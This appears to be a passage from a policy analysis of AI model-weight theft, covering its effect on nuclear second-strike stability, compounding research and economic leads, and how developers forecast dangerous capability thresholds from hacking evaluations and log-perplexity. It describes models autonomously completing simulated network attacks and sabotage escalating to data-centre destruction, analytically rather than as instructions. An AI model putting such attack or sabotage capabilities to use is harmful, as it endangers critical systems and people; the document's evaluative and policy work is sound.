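The tenfold acceleration is a thought experiment, not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a sound way to project AI's effect on science, and they quote researchers who think it might even slow progress by keeping flawed theories in use for longer. Even after a discovery about how to detect submarines, somebody would still have to build the sensors, spread them across the oceans and maintain them, and submarines would remain hidden in the meantime.

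Generous and colleagues recommend that a defender prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery defeats them all. This doesn't require replacing the whole fleet, but they warn that it could start an arms race.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case for the next few years, because the satellites, drones and interceptors that Pimpale describes mostly don't exist. The mid-2030s are much harder to judge, because even a strong argument that AI can't find submarines with today's sensors may not apply to sensors that AI helps to invent.

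### What six months of delay would change

For most of these routes, stealing the weights six months earlier would make little difference, because the target has years to prepare, as it does when armed forces are slow to adopt AI. Suppose the hardware for a disarming strike takes ten years to build. If a rival six months behind in AI steals the weights as soon as a model can design this hardware, the rival finishes building it 120 months later instead of 126. If the target has protected its weapons by then, the rival has no window for a strike.

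The target would probably have plenty of warning, because it could see the satellites being launched. Netting, decoys and new patrol routes would take far less than ten years, although a new class of submarine might take longer. If the defences took 12 years, the thief would have 24 months to strike before they were ready, instead of 18 without the theft. The extra six months would matter only if the thief's leaders chose to start a nuclear war during them.

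A copy stolen in 2026 would also be badly out of date by the mid-2030s, so it would have helped mainly by speeding up the thief's research and industry in the early years.

Attacks on command systems would have a much longer absorption lag than the one month for breaking into ordinary networks, even though they need software rather than factories. The attacker would have to learn how a secret system works, get into equipment that isn't connected to the internet and build a replica to practise on. If that takes three years, a six-month delay again changes little.

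The lag could be much shorter for a state that had already done this work. If its spies had spent years inside a rival's command system and lacked only a usable flaw, a stolen model might find one within weeks. The attack would still have to coincide with a strike on the weapons, so the theft would be decisive only for a state that could already nearly disarm its rival. No state is publicly known to be that close to disarming a major nuclear power.

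The other possible exception is the analysis of intelligence that a state already has. A stolen model could start searching old satellite images as soon as it was running, and might reveal where a rival usually hides its launchers. The rival wouldn't know to change its habits. This would be most useful to a state that has many satellites and a nuclear-armed enemy with few weapons, since finding all of ten launchers is far easier than finding all of 100. Between two such states, a few months could matter a great deal, especially during a crisis.

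### When the thief is the weaker side

A weaker state might steal the leading state's AI model to protect its own nuclear weapons. It could use the model to look for flaws in its command system before the leading state exploited them, and to test whether its decoys would fool AI analysis. If the leading state is close to being able to disarm the weaker one, delaying such a theft by six months could prolong the most dangerous period.

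But theft would restore only part of the balance. The weaker state would still lack the leader's satellites and interceptors, and some of its defences, such as hanging netting or driving its launchers faster, don't require a frontier model. If the theft stayed secret, it might not deter the leader, who could attack without knowing that the weaker state had repaired its defences. The weaker state could also use the stolen model against a third country.

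Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, suggests that China may be content to let the United States reach the most advanced AI first because it expects to put the technology to better use. China would then prioritize espionage, and attacking American AI projects could be counterproductive. Theft may therefore be partly a substitute for sabotage. If a developer makes its weights much harder to steal, a frightened rival might be left with worse options, such as sabotage.

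### Sabotage before the threshold

States may react to the prospect of a disarming capability long before anyone has one. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened governments to consider letting more commanders launch weapons, or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless somebody keeps stopping them. Either change would make retaliation harder to prevent but would also raise the risk of accidental nuclear war.

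*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a state is more likely to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces when it is less confident in its second strike. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was malfunctioning. A government that feared losing its weapons within minutes might leave no time for such a judgement.

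A state might also attack a rival's AI project that it fears. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The paper is about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, also titled *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that built such a system could use it against its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat alone might stop it.

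*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres. It adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Neither condition is easy to meet. A laboratory can hide a model's abilities more easily than a country can hide a missile field, and a government may misjudge which project is dangerous.

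In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the premise that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Mueller's point about China suggests that a superpower might stand by if it thought it could catch up afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried that nations would go to war to prevent a rival's dominance, especially if the rival couldn't credibly promise not to dominate them.

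A rough calculation shows why a state's beliefs matter. Suppose a state thinks that domination by its rival would be five times as bad as the war that would follow an attack on the rival's AI project. If the attack is sure to stop the project, it is worth making when the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. If the attack has an even chance of working, that threshold rises to 40 per cent. A state that puts the chance of domination at 30 per cent would wait in the second case but attack in the first, even if the rival's project would never have produced a disarming capability.

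Pruet and colleagues draw a similar contrast between gradual and abrupt progress. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker side has little reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and can tolerate waiting. If it expects its rival to gain a sudden, decisive advantage, it has much more reason to strike early. They note that a state is less likely to strike early if it believes it has time to respond.

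Preventing theft can make it harder for a rival to check whether its fears that AI could undermine its nuclear deterrent are justified. An intruder who can copy a model can probably also see how capable it is, so a developer that keeps spies out removes one source of that information. Governments could replace some of it by agreeing to disclose what their most advanced models can do, without handing over the weights.

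## Automated AI research and economic leads that compound

Automated AI research could produce the much larger lead that Pimpale's scenario requires. A model that speeds up research helps its developer build a better model sooner, and the better model speeds up research further. If only the leader has such a model, its lead keeps growing regardless of the rival's effort.

### A lead that doubles in six months

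Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its model crosses this threshold, and the model doubles the leader's pace of research. The rival continues at the old pace until its own model crosses the threshold. The table shows each side's progress from the threshold, in months of work at the old pace.

| Month | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
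| 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

After six months the leader is ahead by what used to be a year's progress. The gap then stops growing, because the rival's pace has doubled too. The rival always reaches each level six months after the leader, but if each new model raises the pace further, those six months contain more and more progress.

If the weights are stolen just as the leader crosses the threshold, the theft erases a lead worth six months of progress, and both sides then advance at double pace. A theft three months after the crossing erases nine months of progress, and one six months after it erases 12. Delaying the theft gives the leader more time with a growing lead, but the theft then erases more progress. The leader gains a lasting advantage only if it spends the extra months on things the stolen weights don't include, such as chips, customers or better security for the next model.

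### Experiments need chips

A thief also needs chips to do research at the leader's pace. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. At the earlier guess of 400 chips per 1,000 simultaneous tasks, running them would take about 12,000 chips. A large Chinese company could probably get that many, but it would also have to test the agents' ideas, and training even small trial models takes many more chips.

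Suppose a typical research project takes the leader two weeks, one for thinking and programming and one for running experiments. If a new model does the first part almost instantly, the project takes one week and the pace doubles. A rival with a quarter of the chips needs four weeks for the same experiments, or five weeks in all. If the rival steals the model, the project takes four weeks, so its research speeds up by only 25 per cent. A rival with a tenth of the chips would gain 10 per cent.

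In this example, the thief with a quarter of the chips catches up on the day of the theft and then falls behind. Over the next six months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 12 months, while the thief makes as much as the leader used to make in three. The thief can narrow this gap by copying published ideas, distillation or stealing again. The stolen model might also design experiments that need fewer chips, which would make the theft more valuable than it is in this example.

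*AI 2027* imagines a theft in which the stolen model triples the pace of research, but the leader's next model soon multiplies it by ten. Even if the thief gets the full tripling, the leader's advantage then grows every month by seven months of progress at the old pace. The story is fiction and its multipliers are guesses. It clearly shows what people who expect compounding leads have in mind, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

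### RAND's model of compounding leads

A lead could also compound through the economy. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies competing in artificial general intelligence, defined there as AI that can replace human workers completely. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself so strongly that the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter.

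The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, T, measures how much more productive the leader's technology makes each worker, human or AI. The deployment gap, D, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy. The hardware gap, H, measures how much more capacity the leader has for running AI. All three are logarithms, so zero means the two are equal and 0.5 means the leader is about 65 per cent ahead.

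The leader starts with a temporary advantage in all three. Once that has faded, the gaps change each year as follows, in simplified notation:

> Change in T = aT + bD
>
> Change in D = cT + dD, minus a penalty if D is larger than H
>
> Change in H = mY + eH

Y is the income gap. The coefficients a, d and e describe how each gap's size affects its own growth. If a is −0.14, ideas spread quickly enough to halve the technology gap every five years. If a is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's own research, and the technology gap widens even without the other effects. The other coefficients describe how the gaps affect one another. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology (b), better technology encourages wider use (c), and higher income pays for more hardware (m). When hardware is scarce, only the AI that the leader can run produces experience, so H replaces D in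 the first equation.

With plenty of hardware, the gaps shrink if a + d is negative and ad is larger than bc. Otherwise they grow. Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so ad is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, bc is 0.01 and the lead fades. If b and c are both 0.3, bc is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though each gap would shrink on its own. It grows because technology and deployment reinforce each other, which doesn't require automated research.

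A hardware shortage can either slow the leader or protect it. If investment responds quickly to income, a lead grows despite the shortage when bm exceeds a(e + m). With a and e at −0.2 and m at 0.05, that happens when b exceeds 0.6. The leader then earns enough to buy hardware faster than its hardware advantage shrinks, and the follower can't afford to keep up.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma runs the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

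| Letter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| a | Effect of the technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| d | Effect of the deployment gap on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| e | Effect of the hardware gap on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| b | Effect of deployment on technology | 0 to 1 |
| c | Effect of technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
| m | Effect of income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Some of these ranges are based on history, such as the range for d, which draws on how quickly people adopted smartphones. The ranges for b and c have no empirical basis, and Sytsma chose them to cover everything from no effect to a dominant one.

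### What the simulations found

The lead shrank in roughly a fifth of the runs. In 39 to 62 per cent of runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The table shows how often this happened for different lengths of head start and speeds of investment adjustment.

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
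| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Lengthening the head start from three months to six makes a hundredfold gap six or seven percentage points more likely. Each figure comes from about 500 runs, so chance alone could produce a difference almost that large. The length of the head start barely affects whether a lead shrinks or grows, because that depends on the feedback. It mainly affects how large a growing lead becomes in 20 years.

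These percentages reflect the chosen ranges more than the real world. Any positive value of a makes the lead grow, and five eighths of the range for a is positive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore had self-reinforcing technology by assumption, and 1,942 of those reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, which is about 5 per cent. For someone who thinks ideas will go on spreading faster than AI can speed up research, the relevant figure is 5 per cent rather than the headline one.

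The top of the range for *a* is also a guess. Sytsma assumes that automation makes progress in AI software four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader instead of spreading. Together these assumptions give a value of about 0.5. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the value would be about 0.1.

Even a growing lead may stay small. In the runs where the lead grew but didn't reach a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years. Sytsma's summary of the work, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time for reaching a hundredfold gap of about ten years when technology reinforced itself and 14.5 years when it didn't, although the fastest took three.

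The equations leave out allies, trade and the chance that AI doesn't do what its owners want. They also assume that ideas spread at a constant rate. If a follower put more effort into copying as it fell further behind, some of the gaps that grow without limit in the equations would level off, though at a large size.

### Theft in the model

Sytsma doesn't model theft, but the equations can be used to estimate its effect roughly. A single theft resets the technology lead (T) to zero and leaves deployment (D) and hardware (H) unchanged. Suppose the leader is still 65 per cent ahead in deployment and has plenty of hardware. With the values Sytsma uses to illustrate an intelligence explosion, in which advances in AI speed up further AI research, the leader regains a technology lead of about 5 per cent within a year. With the values for a strong flywheel, it regains about 50 per cent, because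 it quickly learns things from its many users that the thief has no way of learning.

An intruder who copies every new model keeps T at zero. Nothing then widens the deployment gap, and with plenty of hardware the gap halves every two to eight years across Sytsma's range of values. An intruder who kept this access would therefore stop the lead from compounding, even in the runs with an intelligence explosion, provided the copies really put the two sides level.

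Sytsma tests other responses by the follower. In one, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies once the leader's income is five times its own. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 per cent of those with it. Starting the restrictions earlier raised the 12 per cent to about a quarter. A follower likewise has a reason to steal early. A later theft removes a larger technology gap, but by then the leader has a larger lead in deployment and hardware, which copying the weights cannot remove.

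### Stealing the method instead of the model

A spy may gain more from learning how the leader builds its models than from copying one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls the benefit of stealing an algorithmic insight a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply the insight to one generation of models after another. The insight may concern the first stage of training, the later stages that make a raw model useful, or ways of running the finished model.

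The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. A rival with a quarter of the leader's chips and methods a year behind would therefore train as if it had about a twelfth of the leader's computing power. Stealing the missing year of methods would raise that to a quarter, and the rival would benefit in every model it trained afterward. Stolen weights would give it one strong model immediately but wouldn't reduce the computing power needed for its next training run, except where engineers could work out the methods from the weights.

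Some insights give an advantage for only weeks, because a better technique replaces them or somebody else has the same idea, while others stay valuable for years. A thief who wants a hacking tool next month is better off with the weights, but one who wants to compete for the next five years may prefer the methods. Thieves with few chips have the most to gain from methods that require fewer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a forecast written for *AI 2027* as an attempt to quantify such thefts, but don't make their own estimates.

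Methods are harder to guard than weights. A thief has to move terabytes of a frontier model's weights over a network or on a disk, but experts at a RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could be given away in a phone call or at a party. A developer can limit the damage by telling each employee only what they need to know, but at the highest security levels this would seriously slow research. If agents do more of the research, more of it will exist as files and transcripts that a hacker can copy in bulk, though fewer people may need to know about it.

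### How much of the research AI now does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own use of AI in research, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

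Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. There is no standard method for building such an index, and Anthropic used its own models as raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both problems. The direction of the trend is hard to doubt, but different rules could easily have produced a figure of 15 or 40 per cent instead of 26.

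The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 35 per cent faster. If it made 90 per cent of the work twice as fast, research would go about 80 per cent faster. The slower parts become the bottleneck, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it.

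In September Anthropic had still found no sustained twofold acceleration. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that on 5 November an independent monitoring group found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The group is almost certainly METR, which published its assessment that day. The two findings could both be right, because a company can double its pace partly by buying chips and hiring people. A thief who steals the weights gets only the part of the speedup that comes from the model.

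Outsiders can't check how large that part is. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

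AI progress can be fast without being self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes testing for self-sustaining progress with a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease. If the number is 0.4, a 10 per cent improvement in one generation of AI leads to a further 4 per cent in the next, then 1.6 per cent, and the effect dies out after adding about 17 per cent in all. If the number is 1.2, the improvements keep growing, to 12 per cent, then 14.4 per cent. A developer can cross the threshold of 1 in either direction at any level of capability, and the effect may be invisible at first.

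In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation of whether AI's contribution to AI research can sustain an acceleration. They trace each loop from better AI to faster research and back, and multiply the strengths of the links. They conclude that the loops aren't yet strong enough, although they seem to be getting stronger. They also list figures they would like AI companies to publish. They warn that AI might improve at the tests AI researchers use without improving at other valuable work, in which case a lead could compound inside the laboratory but have little effect on the economy.

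Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI self-improvement will never become a runaway loop. In its account, models become central to AI development, but friction grows with scale as agents added to a problem increasingly repeat each other's work. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential. Nobody has good enough data to settle this. Cunningham and his colleagues' estimate is probably the best available, and it suggests that someone who stole model weights in 2026 would have gained a useful research assistant rather than the start of a runaway lead.

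### Whether a lead of 12 to 24 months could last

Anthropic's *2028* argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they act soon. Anthropic says that better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power, so an advantage in chips leads to an advantage in algorithms, and this effect grows as AI does more of the research. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study suggesting that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

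Anthropic would benefit commercially if Chinese competitors fell behind, but the argument about experiments is sound within its limits. Its main weakness is that America already has a large advantage in chips, yet its lead has stayed at about seven months on average since 2023. Anthropic replies that Chinese developers have kept up through smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, and that governments can stop all three. If governments can't, a chip advantage may keep producing a much smaller lead than expected.

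Others argue that ideas and products spread too fast for such a lead to last. Sytsma notes that Britain's near monopoly on industrial machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded. AI models also look close together in everyday use. On Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 in March 2026, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424 (Stanford HAI, 2026). On the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's only 58 per cent of the time. But people choosing between two chat answers are unlikely to notice which model would be better at AI research.

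DeepSeek is often cited as an example of fast diffusion, because its V3 and R1 models rivalled American ones on several tests with far less computing power. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, that figure excluded earlier experiments, and analysts think the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware. Good ideas can make up for some missing chips, but a rival still needs a great many. Sytsma adds that a rival can match the best models and still be behind in deployment and data centres.

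The evidence so far suggests that AI advances spread between developers, but automated research could slow this. Ideas now spread when researchers publish papers or change employers, and when customers distil the products they use. AI agents don't take jobs at competitors, and rivals can't distil the best models if a developer keeps them for internal research. Theft would then be one of the few ways left for rivals to keep up. A lead of 12 to 24 months would depend heavily on the security of weights and methods. Anthropic's three policy recommendations, on chips, distillation and exports, don't cover this.

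## How far ahead a threshold can be recognised

A developer that can sustain extreme security for only a few months has to forecast when its model will cross a threshold so that it can choose those months in advance. The forecast doesn't have to be exact. In the worked example, the rival crosses unaided six months after the leader. The rival takes a month to absorb either a stolen model or its own, so absorption doesn't affect the length of the window. A single theft at the crossing gives a six-month window, and each month of delay after that shortens it by a month. If the crossing could fall in any month from 0 to 11, delaying a theft from month 11 to month 14 cuts the average window from 1.75 months to half a month. If a forecast narrows the crossing to month 5, 6 or 7, delaying a theft from month 7 to month 10 cuts the average window from five months to two. This three-month reduction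 is the same as when everyone knows the date.

A forecast accurate to within a month would therefore be good enough. Forecasts of AI capabilities are rarely that accurate, and some have been wrong by more than a year.

### What makes a threshold usable

Anyone planning around a threshold has to describe the effect they fear specifically enough to test for it. "Can take over a typical hospital's network before the hospital notices" is specific enough, while "dangerous at hacking" is too vague. They also need to know how fast defenders respond. A model that turns a published fix into an attack within a day threatens a hospital that takes two months to install fixes, but hardly threatens a company that installs them within the hour.

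The last requirement is a measurement that changes before the effect appears. A count of successful attacks on hospitals would measure the effect directly, but by the time it rose, the thief would already be using the model. Test scores rise earlier, but they are only a proxy for what the model can do in practice.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions that partly match these. The company tracks a capability closely only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and the capability must be measurable with tests. AI must also make possible something that people could not do with existing tools, such as those of 2021.

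That baseline suits a developer deciding whether its own model needs safeguards, but it is a poor measure of the value of stolen weights. A model can easily outperform the tools of 2021 and still offer a thief little more than an open-weight model they could download today.

### The thresholds developers have declared

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for each capability it tracks. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. The table paraphrases OpenAI's definitions.

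| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Develops working zero-day attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or creates a threat without human help when connected to equipment |
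| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

To judge whether a model has reached a capability level, an internal group of OpenAI leaders weighs the evidence rather than relying on a single score. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

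None of the definitions accounts for how fast defenders respond. A model could reach Critical in hacking and still give a thief little advantage over a company that patches its software quickly, while a model below Critical could be decisive against software that nobody maintains.

The boundary between the levels is also unclear. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes High as including the ability to develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems. The framework's definition of Critical is close to this, mainly adding that the model must do it for many systems and without human help. The levels may change too. Eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

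Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. This decision, too, depends on a judgement about how much help is enough to reach the threshold. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. It also sets lower alert thresholds to warn testers before a model reaches a critical level.

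Anthropic tests for a twofold acceleration of AI research, while OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold acceleration that lasts "several months". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's test comes too late. If "several months" means six, the company would have made as much progress as 30 months at the 2024 pace would bring before the test was met. OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator, an AI that outperforms human research scientists, would come hardly any earlier.

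Testing for a twofold increase gives more warning, but an increase that small is harder to distinguish from measurement error. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly the algorithms for the first stage of training improve. The estimate's 95 per cent range runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the fastest plausible pace is about three times the slowest. A real doubling could fall within that range and go unrecognised for some time.

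### Extrapolating test scores

The simplest forecast extends a past trend. AISI has published enough about its hacking tests to show how well this works. Its experts estimate how long each task would take a human specialist, and they have timed people on over a third of the tasks. AISI then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

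These revisions change a forecast considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks at the required success rate, and eight hours is nearly five doublings from there. Starting from that model, AI would reach eight-hour tasks around the end of 2028 at the pace estimated in November, or in the summer of 2027 at the pace estimated in February. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or longer on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, but neither comes close to explaining an error of more than a year.

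The February estimate had looked solid because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model. No single model determined the trend, but the next model could still depart from it.

AISI's tests also became less informative just as models grew more dangerous. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could measure them only by limiting them to 2.5 million tokens per task. METR has a similar problem with its more general software tasks, and said in May 2026 that its current ones can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

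The LessWrong post proposes a concrete limit to replace OpenAI's definition. Developers would stop when METR finds that models succeed half the time at tasks that take a human two months. Two months is about 330 working hours, roughly 20 times the longest task length METR can measure reliably. At the post's doubling time of three and a half months, models would go from 16-hour tasks to the limit in about 15 months, but METR would need much longer test tasks before it could detect that.

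A developer can allow for some of this uncertainty by setting an alert below the threshold, as Google DeepMind does. Suppose the threshold is a ten-hour task and the developer tests its models every three months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, an alert at 7.7 hours will go off before a model crosses the threshold. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the alert has to be at 6.4 hours, and if it doubles every two months, at 3.5 hours. A developer that set its alert using AISI's November estimate could easily have crossed the threshold between two tests.

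### Partial progress on long tasks

Partial progress can show that a capability is coming while the rate of complete success is still zero. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, but it got halfway on average, which suggested that a later model might soon finish. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, completed all 32 steps.

The method worked less well for AISI's other network, Cooling Tower. One version of Mythos Preview got stuck early, but a newer checkpoint completed the whole attack. AISI points out that large jumps in capability don't always require a new model. When a model gets stuck on one step, its result may not show how well it would do on the later steps.

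Scores can also rise too quickly for developers to get much warning. OpenAI's models solved 27 per cent of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and 76 per cent in November. A developer that tested its models twice a year might have detected the increase only after it had happened.

### Testing with more computation or training

Developers can also try to predict what the next model will do by giving the current one more resources. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest hacking tasks on every attempt under AISI's usual token limit, and all six on every attempt without it. AISI allows 40 times the usual limit on the simulated networks, and thinks models would probably do even better with more.

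A model may need little compute for a task that its predecessor could do only with a great deal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took control of programs far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens. Running an existing model with a very large compute budget may therefore give a few months' notice of what its successor will do routinely.

Testing a model with a large computation budget helps forecast when a threshold will be passed, but it also shows what a state could do now if it stole the model and had enough chips to run it with the same budget. If the model passes the threshold when testers give it 40 times the usual computation, it has already passed the threshold for that state, even if ordinary customers could never afford to use it that way.

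Testers can also gauge how close a model is to a threshold by training it specifically for a dangerous skill, as a thief might. OpenAI does something similar when it makes specialised hacking models for approved customers. It rated GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. OpenAI had already rated the general-purpose Astra as Critical in September, so the next general model passed a level that GPT-5.6 Cyber had not reached even with specialised training. This is one weak case, because OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Cyber as a product rather than a forecast, but it suggests that specialised training can't always reveal what a better underlying model will be able to do.

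### Predicting a large model from smaller ones

Developers train small models before large ones and use the results to forecast how well the large model will predict text. The usual measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. Testers take a text the model has not seen and record the probability the model gave to each token as the next one. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number is better.

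In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that all developers should report this number. He gives figures measured on OpenAI's own code. If the figures are in natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert to the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
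|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, capable of fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, able to make productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative ability in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The measure in the first column changes smoothly and researchers can predict it reasonably well, but the abilities in the last column are much harder to predict. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that hacking and mathematical ability would appear at those levels. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Researchers can therefore use the measure to estimate roughly when a new ability might appear, but not whether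 it will be in hacking, biology or something else.

Log-perplexity can also miss large improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's best result on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by nearly 30 points. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, including the step to reasoning models, and log-perplexity doesn't capture it. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness. Someone relying on the measure in 2024 would have had no warning of the clearest recent jump in general ability.

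The scores are hard to compare between companies because each trains and tests on different data. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, a point that InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. Even so, OpenAI's leaders want to use the measure, together with other tests, to set industry-wide thresholds that developers may pass only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). Mowshowitz supports publishing the scores as one measure among several, which seems the right use for them. A sharp fall in log-perplexity is a good reason to test a model more widely, but a flat score does not justify less caution.

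### Forecasts by experts

Experts can in principle account for everything that a single trend leaves out, but their forecasts of recent AI progress have been poor, mostly because they underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a strong record of forecasting, wrote in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AISI's specialists had the best available data on hacking but wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would take over their hardest simulated network.

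Developers' forecasts about their own next models may be better than outsiders', because developers can see results that nobody else can. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that any new model might reach High in hacking, and one did within about two months. But OpenAI also decides when to apply that label, so it was partly predicting its own decision.

Experts who underestimate AI test scores may still overestimate the effects of AI, since high scores can come years before much changes outside the laboratory. They could also be wrong about next year's scores but right about next year's economy.

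### The notice that OpenAI gave

OpenAI's announcements about hacking are a rare case where the dates of both the warning and the declaration are public. On 10 December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3 Codex as High, so the public had about two months' notice.

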